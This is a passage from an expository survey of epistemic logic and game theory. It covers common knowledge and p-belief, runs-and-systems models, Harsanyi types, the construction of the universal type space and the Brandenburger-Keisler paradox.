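2. A knows that B knows E if E includes every block of B's that overlaps A's block.
3. A knows that B knows that A knows E if E includes every block of A's that overlaps one of the blocks in step 2.
4. Continuing in this way, every such statement is true if and only if E includes all the worlds that one can reach from the actual world by moving within A's and B's blocks in turn.
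5. The worlds that one can reach in this way are exactly one block of the meet.

In the coin example, every world is reachable from world 1. A's block leads to worlds 2, 5 and 6. B's blocks then lead from world 1 to worlds 3 and 7, and from world 2 to worlds 4 and 8. The meet therefore has a single block containing all eight worlds, so an event is common knowledge only if it holds in all of them, whatever the agents remember. For instance, it is common knowledge that A's probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1.

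Both agents can still know an informative fact. In world 1, both know that at least one of them remembers heads, because each remembers heads. But A cannot rule out world 2, where B remembers tails and would not know whether either of them remembers heads. So in world 1, A does not know that B knows that at least one of them remembers heads.

If we use probabilities instead of knowledge, more than one level can hold. In worlds 1 and 5, where both agents remember heads, both give heads a probability of at least 0.74. Each also gives probability 0.74 to the other remembering heads, and therefore to both of them remembering heads. So both give probability at least 0.74 to the statement "both give heads at least 0.74", and the same is true at every higher level. *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* calls this *common p-belief*, here with p = 0.74. Unlike common knowledge, common p-belief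 with p below 1 can be mistaken. In world 5, for example, heads is a common 0.74-belief although the coin landed tails.

### What a public display changes

Now suppose that a screen always shows how the coin landed, and that both agents always remember what it shows. The eight worlds and their prior stay the same, but the agents can tell more of the worlds apart. A's blocks are now {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, and B's are {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5, 7} and {6, 8}. From world 1 one can reach worlds 2, 3 and 4, but none of the worlds in which the coin is tails. The meet has two blocks, one for heads and one for tails, so the result of the toss is common knowledge. The agents' glimpses are still not common knowledge. For example, if A remembers glimpsing heads and the screen shows heads, A assigns a probability of only 0.8 to B having glimpsed heads.

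When the screen shows heads, everyone knows that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an event like this, which everyone knows whenever it happens, a *common truism*. A common truism is common knowledge whenever it happens, and anything else that is common knowledge follows from a common truism. If the screen sometimes showed the wrong side, the agents would still have common knowledge of what it showed, but not of how the coin landed.

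The result would also be common knowledge if each agent had a private screen that worked in every world, because the blocks would be the same as before. But suppose each private screen stays dark one time in a hundred, independently of everything else. When both screens work and show heads, A knows the coin is heads and gives probability 0.99 to B's knowing it. Still, A cannot rule out a world where B's screen is dark, and in that world B cannot rule out tails, so the result is not common knowledge. A display is public in these models if, in every world, it enters both agents' memories or neither's.

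*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* gives the extreme case, in which processors base all their knowledge on a single shared memory. Their blocks are identical, so whatever one processor knows is common knowledge among them all.

The cook's announcement in the barbecue puzzle works like the screen. With three diners there are again eight worlds, one for each combination of clean and messy faces. Before the cook speaks, each diner's blocks pair worlds that differ only in that diner's own face, so changing one face at a time connects all eight worlds. If the cook always speaks when he sees a messy face, and never otherwise, every diner remembers whether he spoke, so no block contains both the all-clean world and any of the other seven. The announcement therefore makes it common knowledge that someone is messy, but leaves the seven remaining worlds connected. A cook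 who spoke only when he saw at least two messy faces would divide the worlds differently.

### Memory states that change over time

A partition shows which worlds an agent can't tell apart, but not why. Halpern (2003) argues in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* that leaving out the reason can hide mistakes, and discusses a game that Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997. In this game, an agent starts at one of two points, x₁ or x₂, and knows which. It can stop or continue. If it continues, it must choose left or right, but by then it has forgotten where it started, so the modeller puts the two later situations in the same block.

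The best plan is to stop at x₁, continue at x₂ and then go right. But an agent at x₁ seems to do better by switching to a plan to continue at x₁, stop at x₂ and go left. Halpern points out that this works only if the agent remembers having switched. If it does, it can work out at the later choice that it must have started at x₁, so the two later situations did not belong in the same block. The puzzle arises because the modeller never specified whether the agent remembers its current plan.

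In the *runs and systems* model, which Joseph Halpern, Ronald Fagin, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi developed for networks of computers, the modeller has to specify this. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, start from global states, which combine every agent's local state (its memory state) with the state of the environment, and then add time:

- A *run* gives a global state for each time 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is one complete history.
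- A *system* is a set of runs, namely all the histories that could happen.
- A *point* is a run together with a time.

An agent cannot distinguish two points if it has the same local state in both. The contents of its memory therefore determine the blocks, so the modeller does not draw them separately. A point serves as a possible world that also has a past and a future. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* adds that one can assign probabilities to the runs.

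The modeller decides what belongs in the local state. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) recommends including whatever information the agent may use to decide what to do. For a machine with finitely many internal states, the local state is often its current internal state. A forgetful agent needs no special treatment, because its local state leaves out what it has forgotten.

Fagin and colleagues illustrate the model with a sender and a receiver on a line that may lose any message. The sender has one bit, 0 or 1, and sends it every round until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver starts sending acknowledgements once it has the bit, and never stops. The sender has four local states, since its bit is 0 or 1 and it either has or has not received an acknowledgement. The receiver has three, since it has received nothing, 0 or 1.

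These few states are enough for knowledge about knowledge. At every point where the receiver is in the state "received 0", the bit is 0, so the receiver knows the bit. At every point where the sender has bit 0 and an acknowledgement, the receiver is in that state, so the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. Neither machine contains a description of the other. Fagin and colleagues say explicitly that an outside observer ascribes this kind of knowledge to the agents. They do not assume that an agent computes what it knows or could answer questions about it.

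The bit never becomes common knowledge, even after the sender has its acknowledgement. Following the blocks shows why:

1. The receiver cannot rule out that the line lost all its acknowledgements.
2. A sender without an acknowledgement cannot rule out that the receiver has received nothing.
3. A receiver that has received nothing cannot rule out that the bit is 1.

Acknowledging the acknowledgement would only make this chain longer. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* proves in general that agents cannot gain common knowledge by communicating when messages are not guaranteed to arrive.

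### Harsanyi's types

Economists had a notation for the same idea before either of these models. In Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players, I–III* (1967–68), the players are uncertain about things like one another's payoffs, available strategies and information. A player's *type* is its whole private situation, which determines its beliefs about nature and about the other players' types. Halpern describes a local state as essentially what game theorists call a type.

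In the coin example, each agent has two types, one that remembers heads and one that remembers tails. Dividing the first, second, fifth and sixth rows of the table by 0.5 gives the belief of the A that remembers heads:

| Coin | B's type | Probability for an A that remembers heads |
|---|---|---|
| heads | remembers heads | 0.72 |
| heads | remembers tails | 0.18 |
| tails | remembers heads | 0.02 |
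| tails | remembers tails | 0.08 |

The other three types have similar lists. The four lists together determine every order of belief, without a prior or a table of worlds. For example, the two probabilities for heads add to 0.9, and the two for a B that remembers heads add to 0.74. The entry "remembers heads" refers to that type's own list, which gives B's beliefs about A. The types refer to each other in a loop, as in Brandenburger's game with the stacks of coins, but each list has only four numbers.

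When there is a common prior, a type's belief is that prior conditioned on the type. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, writes the belief in an event as the probability of the type and the event together, divided by the probability of the type. This is the same formula as for updating on a memory state. Harsanyi calls a game "consistent" if all the players' beliefs come from conditioning one "basic" distribution. Types do not require a common prior, and he also considers "inconsistent" games, in which no such distribution exists.

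Bach and Perea (2023), in *Structure-preserving transformations of epistemic models*, give explicit procedures for converting models with finitely many worlds into models with types, and back. Their models are about the players' choices instead of the coin. To convert worlds into types, they turn each block of a player's partition into a type, whose belief is that player's own prior conditioned on the block.

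Their example has three worlds and two players with different priors:

| World | Alice chooses | Bob chooses | Alice's prior | Bob's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | a | d | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | b | d | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each player knows only their own choice, so Alice's blocks are {1, 2} and {3}, Bob's are {1} and {2, 3}, and each player has two types. When Alice chooses a, she assigns probability 0.2 ÷ 0.7 = 2/7 to Bob choosing c and 5/7 to him choosing d. When Bob chooses d, he is certain that Alice chooses b, because his prior assigns zero probability to world 2.

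In world 2, Bob is therefore certain of something false. World 2 is in the set he shares with Alice, but his belief is not well-specified, because he gives the truth probability zero. Alice can tell that this may have happened, because when she chooses a, she assigns probability 5/7 to Bob being certain that she chooses b. A shared set of worlds gives both agents definite beliefs about each other, but does not by itself make those beliefs well-specified.

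Bach and Perea prove that both conversions preserve every player's belief hierarchy, and that if the original model has a common prior, so does the converted one. But converting a model into types and back can produce a different model with the same belief hierarchies, because a world specifies every player's choices and beliefs, while a type specifies only beliefs. Removing superfluous worlds and types makes the conversions inverses of each other.

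## Can one set of worlds contain every consistent belief about beliefs?

In the table of eight worlds, both agents are certain that B's glimpses are right eight times in ten. The table has no row in which A suspects that B was guessing. The modeller can add such rows, but the longer table will still have no row in which B suspects that A has this suspicion. Any finite table leaves out some beliefs that the agents could have.

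Leaving a belief out of a model can matter even when no player holds that belief at the start. Meier (2006), in *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces*, points to games in which players take turns. A player who sees an unexpected move looks for a belief that would make the move sensible for the opponent, but can attribute that belief to the opponent only if the model includes a type that holds it.

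Heifetz and Samet's *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (1998) distinguishes two ways of describing an agent's beliefs, each with a weakness. The first is to write out the belief hierarchy order by order. This uses only the states of nature, so "all possible beliefs" has a clear meaning, but it gives an endless list of distributions, and an agent needs a single distribution to work out its expected payoff. The second is to use Harsanyi's types. Each type has a single distribution, but over the types of one particular model, so "all possible types" has no meaning until someone chooses a model. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that the two descriptions are equivalent under certain conditions, so neither weakness matters when those conditions hold.

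### Building the hierarchy

Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave another version of the proof in 1993, in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*. Oyama (2015), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, presents it for two agents. Let S be the set of states of nature, and let Δ(X) be the set of all probability distributions on a set X. Then define:

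- X₀ = S
- X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀)
- X₂ = X₁ × Δ(X₁)
- in general, Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ × Δ(Xₙ)

The sign × means pairing a member of one set with a member of the other, so a point of X₁ is a state of nature together with a belief about nature. A point of X₂ adds a second-order belief. A's first-order belief, δ₁, is a distribution on X₀. A's second-order belief, δ₂, is a distribution on X₁, so it is a joint distribution over the state of nature and B's first-order belief. A's hierarchy is the list (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, …), and B has a list of the same form.

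Take the A who remembers heads in the eight-world table. Here δ₁ gives heads probability 0.9. A point of X₁ consists of a side of the coin and B's probability of heads, and δ₂ gives these points the following probabilities:

- 0.72 to (heads, 0.8)
- 0.18 to (heads, 0.2)
- 0.02 to (tails, 0.8)
- 0.08 to (tails, 0.2)

These numbers are the same as in Harsanyi's list for this type, but B's actual belief has replaced the label "remembers heads". A's belief has to be about the coin and B's belief together because A may think the two are connected. Here A gives probability 0.9 to heads, 0.74 to B being fairly confident of heads, and 0.72 to both. If A thought the two were independent, A would give both a probability of 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.67.

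The sets grow quickly, even for a coin. B's first-order belief can be any number from 0 to 1, so Δ(X₁) contains every distribution over a continuum of points, and Δ(X₂) contains every distribution over those distributions. For this reason, *Data as Commodity* (2025) calls the complete space "the correct general answer" but "useless for computation".

### Coherence

So far, A's orders of belief can contradict each other. Suppose that δ₁ gives heads probability 0.9, while δ₂ gives 0.5 to (heads, 0.8), 0.2 to (heads, 0.2) and the remaining 0.3 to tails. According to δ₂, the probability of heads is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so A has two different probabilities for heads. This cannot happen in the eight-world table, where 0.72 + 0.18 = 0.9.

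A hierarchy is *coherent* if each order of belief agrees with the one before it wherever they overlap. For every k ≥ 2, δₖ must reduce to δₖ₋₁ when the last component of the points it covers is ignored. A's beliefs can be coherent without being right or even sensible. For example, A can coherently be certain of heads, certain that B is certain of tails, and certain that B thinks A agrees with B.

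### From an endless list to a single belief

Each δₖ covers only finitely many orders of B's beliefs, but some events involve every order. In one such event, B gives heads a probability of at least 0.74, gives a probability of at least 0.74 to A doing so, and so on without end. No single δₖ assigns this event a probability.

Andrei Kolmogorov's extension theorem fills the gap. For example, suppose we toss a coin forever and have probabilities for the first toss, for the first two tosses, for the first three, and so on, with each set of probabilities agreeing with the one before. Then exactly one countably additive distribution over endless sequences of tosses agrees with all of them. If the coin is fair, the first n tosses are all tails with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the probability that heads never comes up must be 0, even though this event depends on infinitely many tosses.

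In a belief hierarchy, the state of nature takes the place of the first toss, B's first-order belief that of the second, B's second-order belief that of the third, and so on. Let T₀ be the set of all hierarchies, coherent or not. If A's hierarchy is coherent, then by the theorem it corresponds to exactly one distribution on S × T₀, which is a single belief about nature and B's entire hierarchy. Conversely, any distribution on S × T₀ determines probabilities for X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, and these always form a coherent hierarchy. The set of coherent hierarchies, T₁, therefore matches Δ(S × T₀) one to one.

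### Why coherence has to be common knowledge

T₁ is matched with distributions over the larger set T₀, so A can be coherent and still think that B may not be. For instance, A might give probability 0.1 to B having the contradictory beliefs described above. With such beliefs, B would have no single belief about nature and A's hierarchy, so A cannot have a definite view of B's belief about them.

Brandenburger and Dekel deal with this by removing hierarchies in rounds:

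1. T₁ contains the coherent hierarchies.
2. T₂ contains the members of T₁ that are certain that the other agent's hierarchy is in T₁.
3. T₃ contains the members of T₁ that are certain that the other agent's hierarchy is in T₂, and so on.
4. T contains the hierarchies that survive every round.

An agent whose hierarchy is in T is coherent, is certain that the other is coherent, is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Brandenburger and Dekel call this common knowledge of coherency, but Oyama's term, common certainty, is more exact because each level requires only probability one.

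Such an agent gives probability one to S × T₁, to S × T₂, and to every later set in the series. Because its beliefs are countably additive, it also gives probability one to what all these sets have in common, which is S × T. It therefore gives no probability to anything outside T, and the match closes:

T ↔ Δ(S × T)

The hierarchies in T correspond one-to-one with the possible beliefs about nature and the other agent's hierarchy in T. The hierarchies can therefore serve as Harsanyi's types.

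### Why the circle is not vicious

The definition of a type is not circular, even though T appears on both sides of the formula. The construction starts with S, builds each Xₙ from sets that already exist, and then selects T from the resulting lists. The theorem then shows that T matches Δ(S × T). *A Homeomorphism Theorem for the Universal Type Space* (Hellwig 2016) makes the same point, that the equivalence results eliminate the circularity because one can specify a type as a hierarchy first and derive its belief about types afterwards.

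Endless sequences of coin tosses behave similarly. Each consists of one toss followed by another endless sequence, so the sequences correspond one-to-one with pairs of a toss and a sequence. This creates no paradox, because we can define an endless sequence without mentioning the set of all of them.

Cantor's argument does not rule out the match, because Δ(S × T) contains only countably additive distributions, not every set of types. Brandenburger and Dekel's construction assigns beliefs to points so that they fit together, because each point is itself a list of beliefs. The earlier observation that the number line has enough points for all such beliefs did not show that such an assignment was possible.

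### Small models inside the large one

In any model, the types' distributions determine each type's whole hierarchy, which is always in T. The two A-types in the coin example correspond to two points of T, and so do the two B-types. At each of these points, the agent is certain that the other agent's hierarchy is one of the two in the example, so T contains the small model as a self-contained part.

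A type space is *universal* if every type space with the same agents and states of nature maps into it in exactly one way that preserves all the beliefs. T is universal, and any other universal space is the same as T except for how its types are labeled. This is because each of the two spaces maps into the other, and the only belief-preserving map from a universal space to itself leaves every type where it was. Going from one space to the other and back therefore returns every type to where it started.

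This partly justifies using small models. *Coherent beliefs are not always types* (Heifetz and Samet 1999) explains that an analysis done in a convenient type space, even a finite one, remains valid when transferred to the universal space. But the modeller cannot learn from the theorem which small part of T the real agents are in.

T also does not make the agents' beliefs well-specified. Even if nature is just a coin, T has as many members as the number line has points. A distribution can give positive probability to at most countably many of them, so whatever A believes, A must give probability zero to almost every exact hierarchy that B could have. T is guaranteed to contain B's hierarchy, but A may still give that hierarchy probability zero.

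### How much structure must nature have?

Kolmogorov's theorem requires some assumptions about the underlying sets, and the proofs differ mainly in how they ensure that these assumptions hold. Mertens and Zamir assumed that the states of nature form a *compact* space. The interval from 0 to 100, including both endpoints, is compact, but the whole number line is not, because a sequence of points on it can grow without bound.

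Brandenburger and Dekel needed to assume only that S, the space of states of nature, is *Polish*. This means it has a suitable notion of distance, some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily close to every point, and no limit points are missing. The number line is Polish, so their theorem covers a price that could be any number. If S is Polish, so is Δ(S), and so is the product of countably many Polish spaces. The assumption about nature therefore carries over to every order of belief, and Kolmogorov's theorem applies throughout.

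Heifetz extended the result in 1993 to *Hausdorff* spaces, in which any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, but he had to impose extra regularity conditions on the beliefs. A finite set of states satisfies all these assumptions, so the differences between the proofs don't matter for a coin or a pack of cards.

In *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, Heifetz and Samet drop distance and nearness and assume only a *measurable* space, which is a set with a list of the subsets, called events, that can have probabilities. Their definition of "coherent" already includes the common certainty of coherence that Brandenburger and Dekel imposed in rounds. They prove that a universal type space still exists, but it leaves out some hierarchies that are coherent in this stricter sense, because those hierarchies do not belong to any type.

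### A coherent hierarchy that no type has

The counterexample starts from an older one by Andersen and Jessen, which uses an infinite sequence C₀, C₁, C₂, … of sets of numbers between 0 and 1. Each set contains the next one, and no number belongs to all of them. Yet any ordinary set that covers even one of them, such as a collection of intervals, has total length 1. One can therefore draw a number at random from any of the sets, with the chance of landing in an interval equal to the interval's length.

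Drawing a number from Cₖ and writing it down k + 1 times gives a distribution over lists of k + 1 equal numbers, the first from C₀, the second from C₁, and so on. The distributions for different k agree with each other, because deleting the last number from a list leaves a list of the kind produced for k − 1. But no single distribution over infinite lists agrees with all of them. It would have to give probability 1 to lists whose numbers are all equal, and no such list exists, because the repeated number would have to belong to every Cₖ and no number does.

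This does not yet concern beliefs, since in a hierarchy one cannot choose a new set at each order. Once S is fixed, so are Δ(S) and all the later sets. Heifetz and Samet get round this by letting each state of nature be an endless list of numbers, with one number from each of C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. They then use a sequence of such states, s₀, s₁, s₂, …, to describe nature and B's beliefs:

- The true state of nature is s₀.
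- B is certain that it is s₁.
- B is certain that A is certain that it is s₂.
- B is certain that A is certain that B is certain that it is s₃, and so on.

A does not know these states, but is certain that each number in a state moves one place along in the next. For example, the number from C₀ in s₀ is also the number from C₁ in s₁, the number from C₂ in s₂, and so on.

This is possible for any finite number of states, so each order of A's belief is a proper probability distribution and A's hierarchy is coherent. But if A had a single countably additive belief about nature and B's whole hierarchy, A would be certain that the pattern continues forever. That would require a number that belongs to every Cₖ, and no such number exists. So no type in any type space has A's hierarchy.

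The example is valid but far removed from ordinary uncertainty. The sets Cₖ have no definite length, and proving that such sets exist requires the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume that a set exists without a rule for picking out its members. No such hierarchy can arise when the possible states of nature form a Polish space, as they do for a coin toss or a price.

### What "every belief" means

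"Every consistent belief" could therefore mean every hierarchy with common certainty of coherence, or only the hierarchies that some type in some model has. On a Polish or compact space, these two sets of hierarchies are the same. On measurable spaces in general, only the second set forms a type space.

In their 1998 construction, Heifetz and Samet collect the hierarchies of every type in every type space over S. They do not need Kolmogorov's theorem, because each hierarchy comes from a type that already has a single countably additive belief. They show that it does not matter which type a hierarchy came from, and that the collection is itself a type space into which all the others fit.

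Their 1999 paper instead reaches the same space by elimination. It starts with all the hierarchies that have common certainty of coherence and removes those that do not extend to a single belief. It then removes any remaining hierarchies that give positive probability to the ones just removed, and repeats this step. If infinitely many rounds are not enough, the process continues with what is left after all of them. It eventually stops, and what remains is the universal space.

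Pintér (2008) disputes the counterexample in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, where he claims to prove that on any measurable space every hierarchy with common certainty of coherence belongs to a type. He argues that Heifetz and Samet's hierarchy falls outside his theorem, and that they confuse products whose factors are in a different order. This objection looks weak, since reordering a product's factors only relabels its points and does not change which sets count as events. Pintér's 2012 version is an unpublished working paper, and *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems* (2017) treats the counterexample as settled.

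### Later results

Some later work extends the construction to agents who observe an event they had given probability zero, such as a player who sees an unexpected move. The usual rule for updating beliefs divides by the event's probability, so it doesn't tell these agents what to believe. *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)* (2023) describes hierarchies in which every order of belief is a collection of distributions, one for each event the agent might learn. Guarino (2022), in *Topology-Free Type Structures with Conditioning Events*, proves that a universal space exists for these beliefs, again without any assumption about distance, even if there are uncountably many events the agent might learn.

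Other results concern what it means for two hierarchies to be similar. In Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989, A's computer sends B a message only if nature is in a certain state. Both computers automatically confirm every message they receive, and each message has a small chance of getting lost. Each agent sees only how many messages its own computer has sent. If A's computer has sent n messages, with n at least 1, A's beliefs up to order 2n − 1 are the same as if the state were common knowledge, but A's beliefs at order 2n are different.

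In the original construction, differences at high orders add little to the distance between hierarchies, so A's hierarchy gets closer to common certainty of the state as n grows. But A's best action may still depend on the orders that differ. Hellwig uses a stricter measure of distance that gives every order equal weight, so A's hierarchy never gets close. He proves that hierarchies still match beliefs about hierarchies, with small changes in one producing small changes in the other. His proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the number line.

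A model can have a type for every belief about its own types and still omit some hierarchies. *Iterated dominance* repeatedly deletes strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. *Iterated dominance revisited* shows that in a model with a type for every belief about its own types, the surviving strategies can differ from those that rational players could choose if they commonly believed in each other's rationality. This can happen even in a finite game unless the model meets certain topological conditions, although game theorists often assume that the two sets of strategies are the same.

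When S is Polish, T contains every hierarchy that a type can have, but in some infinite games these hierarchies may not justify every rationalizable strategy. A strategy is *rationalizable* if it survives the repeated deletion of strategies that are not a best response to any belief about the surviving ones. In finite games, each rationalizable strategy is a best response for some type in T that is certain that the other player is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Zoble (2025) proves in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* that, if the continuum hypothesis holds, some infinite game has a rationalizable strategy with no such type. Each step of the justification has a suitable belief, but these beliefs do not combine into a hierarchy. The problem does not arise in games with bounded payoffs and Polish sets of strategies under axioms that give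 every set of numbers a well-defined length, which rules out the axiom of choice.

Countable additivity matters as much as the assumptions about nature. The economist Leonard Savage derived probabilities from a person's preferences between gambles, but his axioms guarantee only that the probabilities of finitely many exclusive events add up. Meier therefore examines agents whose beliefs are only finitely additive. For these agents, all the finite orders of belief together may be consistent with more than one belief about the other agent's hierarchy. Meier proves that a universal type space still exists if one fixes in advance how many events may be combined into a new event. But if every set of worlds must count as an event, no universal type space exists with at least two players and two states of nature.

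## Which beliefs about beliefs stay impossible in every model?

The universal type space has a type for every countably additive belief about nature and the other agent's type. In 2006, Brandenburger and Keisler nevertheless published a combination of beliefs that no model can contain:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

The word "assumes" has a special meaning here. An agent *believes* a statement if it holds in every situation the agent considers possible. The agent *assumes* the statement if, in addition, it holds in no other situation. An assumption is therefore the agent's strongest belief, which implies all the others. For example, if all Bob knows about a die is that it landed on an even number, he considers 2, 4 and 6 possible. He believes that the number is even, that it is not 5 and that it is more than 1, but he assumes only that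 it is even.

The contradiction appears when we ask whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

- Suppose she does. She thinks that Bob assumes exactly this about her, so in her view his assumption is right. Then she does not believe that it is wrong.
- Suppose she does not. She thinks that Bob assumes she has a belief that she lacks, so in her view his assumption is wrong. Then she does believe that it is wrong.

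This version relies on Ann knowing her own beliefs. The formal version does not.

### The sentence in a small model

In Brandenburger and Keisler's *belief model*, each player has a set of memory states. A player considers at least one of the other player's states possible in every state, and rules out at least one of them in some state. The model does not require probabilities or beliefs about oneself.

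"Bob's assumption is wrong" now means that Bob rules out the memory state Ann is really in. Let D be the set of Ann's memory states in which she is certain of this. A state x is in D if, in every state of Bob's that Ann considers possible in x, Bob rules out x. Here is a model with two states for each player:

| Memory state | States of the other player considered possible |
|---|---|
| Ann's a₁ | b₁ and b₂ |
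| Ann's a₂ | b₁ |
| Bob's b₁ | a₁ |
| Bob's b₂ | a₂ |

State a₁ is not in D, because in a₁ Ann considers b₁ possible, and in b₁ Bob considers a₁ possible. State a₂ is in D, because in a₂ Ann considers only b₁ possible, and in b₁ Bob rules out a₂. So D is {a₂}, and in b₂ Bob assumes D.

Suppose we add a state a₃ in which Ann believes that Bob assumes D. In a₃ she must consider only b₂ possible. In b₂ Bob considers only a₂ possible, so he rules out a₃. That puts a₃ in D, which grows to {a₂, a₃}, and Bob no longer assumes it. If we change b₂ so that he also considers a₃ possible, D shrinks back to {a₂}, and again he does not assume it.

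No other choice of states works either:

1. Suppose that in some state x Ann believes that Bob assumes D. She considers at least one of Bob's states possible, and in each state she considers possible, Bob considers exactly the members of D possible.
2. If x is in D, Bob considers x possible in all these states. But by the definition of D, he rules x out in all of them.
3. If x is not in D, Bob rules x out in all these states. By the definition of D, x is then in D.

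Ann can still consider it possible that Bob assumes D, as she does in a₁. She just cannot be certain of it.

### Why no model is complete for its own language

Brandenburger and Keisler call a model *complete* for a language if each player can assume every statement about the other player that is expressible in the language and true in at least one of the other player's states. They prove that no belief model is complete for its own first-order language. This language has "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", and can describe which states each player considers possible.

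Besides deriving the contradiction above, the proof must show that D has at least one member, because otherwise completeness doesn't require Bob to be able to assume D. Suppose a model is complete.

1. A trivially true statement holds in every state. Each player can assume it, so each has a state in which they rule out nothing.
2. "Bob rules out nothing" is therefore true in some state, so Ann has a state in which she believes it.
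3. For the same reason, Bob has a state in which he believes that Ann believes it, and Ann has a state x in which she believes that Bob believes that she believes it.
4. Suppose that x is not in D. Then in x Ann considers possible some state y in which Bob considers x possible. In y, Bob believes that Ann believes that he rules out nothing. He considers x possible, so Ann does believe this in x. She considers y possible, so in y Bob rules out nothing.
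5. What Bob believes in y must then be true in every state of Ann's. In one of those states she rules out nothing herself, so Bob rules out nothing in any of his states. The definition of a belief model excludes this, so x is in D.
6. Since D has a member, Bob has a state in which he assumes D, and Ann has one in which she believes that he does. This is the impossible combination.

A *hole* is a statement that is true in some state but that the other player never assumes. The proof shows that in every model, at least one of six short statements is a hole: a trivial truth, D, "Bob assumes D", and the three statements in steps 2 and 3 about Bob ruling out nothing. In the small model above, "Bob assumes D" is a hole because it is true in b₂ but Ann does not believe it in any of her states.

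Cantor's argument shows that a model cannot have a belief for every set of states. This theorem holds even if the language has only countably many statements and the players have far more memory states than that, because adding a memory state can change which states the existing statements describe.

The theorem depends on the word "assumes". If the players only have to be able to *believe* each statement, two players with infinitely many states can do so, because for each state of Bob's, Ann can have a state in which she is certain of it. The theorem also applies only when both players must be able to assume every statement about each other. If only Ann must, the modeller can give her one memory state for each nonempty set of Bob's. Modal logic is the logic of operators such as "Ann believes that". Brandenburger and Keisler left open whether a model could be complete for the modal statements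 that mention beliefs but not assumptions.

### Russell's paradox and Lawvere's fixed points

Bertrand Russell asked whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself. Either answer implies its opposite. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) puts D into the same form by combining both players' beliefs into a single relation. Ann's state x *reaches* her state x′ if in x she considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers x′ possible. D is the set of Ann's states that do not reach themselves.

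They then reduce the theorem to an argument that the mathematician F. William Lawvere published in 1969. Suppose that in state x Ann believes that Bob assumes some statement p about her. Then p is true in x if and only if x reaches itself:

- If p is true in x, Bob considers x possible in every state of his that Ann considers possible, and there is at least one of these. So x reaches itself.
- If x reaches itself, Ann considers possible a state in which Bob considers x possible. In that state he considers possible only the states where p is true, so p is true in x.

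Let O be any operation on truth values, and let p be O applied to "this state reaches itself". Applying O to the truth value of "x reaches itself" must then leave it unchanged, so that truth value is a *fixed point* of O. "Not" has no fixed point, because it swaps true and false. So if O is "not", which makes p the statement D, Ann cannot have such a state.

Lawvere's original argument has the same form with one agent instead of two, and it also yields Cantor's theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Abramsky and Zvesper extend the two-player version to chains of any length, such as "Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes…".

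Stating the paradox in modal logic takes care because D refers back to the state in which Ann holds the belief. In *Understanding the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox*, Pacuit (2007) first used models that list the sets of states each player believes. He found hybrid logic, which adds names for individual states, more convenient and used it to derive the paradox as a theorem.

Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares it with G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it". Moore's sentence can be true, but agents with consistent beliefs cannot believe it if they always believe that they have the beliefs they have. Ann cannot believe that Bob assumes D even if she lacks this kind of self-knowledge, as long as she considers at least one of his states possible.

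### Why the universal type space can still exist

The universal type space must include a type for every countably additive distribution, but for some statements there may be no type that considers possible exactly the types for which the statement is true.

To compare the two requirements, we say that a type considers another agent's type possible if it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that type. When nature is Polish, the types that a type considers possible form a closed set, and for every nonempty closed set, some type considers exactly its members possible. The theorem's other conditions are easy to meet. Some type rules out nothing, and if a statement is true of at least one type, another type believes the statement by being certain of that type. The hole must therefore be at D, so D is not closed.

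Bob can still be certain of D, for instance by being certain that Ann has one particular type in D. But if he considers every type in D possible, he also considers some types outside D possible, so he does not assume D.

### Languages without "not"

Brandenburger and Keisler also prove that complete models exist if the language has "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but not "not". The players in their construction can assume every nonempty compact set of states. The permitted operations all turn compact sets into compact sets, so every statement in the language that is true in some state describes a set that the players can assume. Negation can produce a set that is not compact, such as the numbers outside a compact interval.

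This language cannot express D, but it can express the opposite, that Ann considers a state possible in which Bob does not rule out the state she is in. So Bob can assume that Ann thinks he may be right about her, but not that she is certain he is wrong.

Lawvere's argument shows why removing "not" helps. With the other connectives, making part of a statement true never makes the whole statement false. Abramsky and Zvesper point out that such operations have fixed points, so the argument produces no contradiction. They use general methods from computer science to build further complete models, including one in which the players can assume any nonempty set of states smaller than a certain extremely large infinite size.

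Game theorists need complete models for some derivations of how rational players will behave. Brandenburger and Keisler asked whether some language is weak enough to have complete models for every game but rich enough to express rationality and support these derivations.

Some models let players rank several probability distributions in order of importance. One theorem showed that if such a model is complete and its beliefs vary continuously, the players cannot all be rational and commonly assume each other's rationality, in a sense of "assume" adapted to such rankings. Keisler and Lee (2023) later proved in *Common Assumption of Rationality* that this is possible in other complete models. The players then choose strategies that survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated ones, meaning those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The results differ because the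 models require different amounts of caution before a player counts as assuming something.

### Knowledge has no universal space

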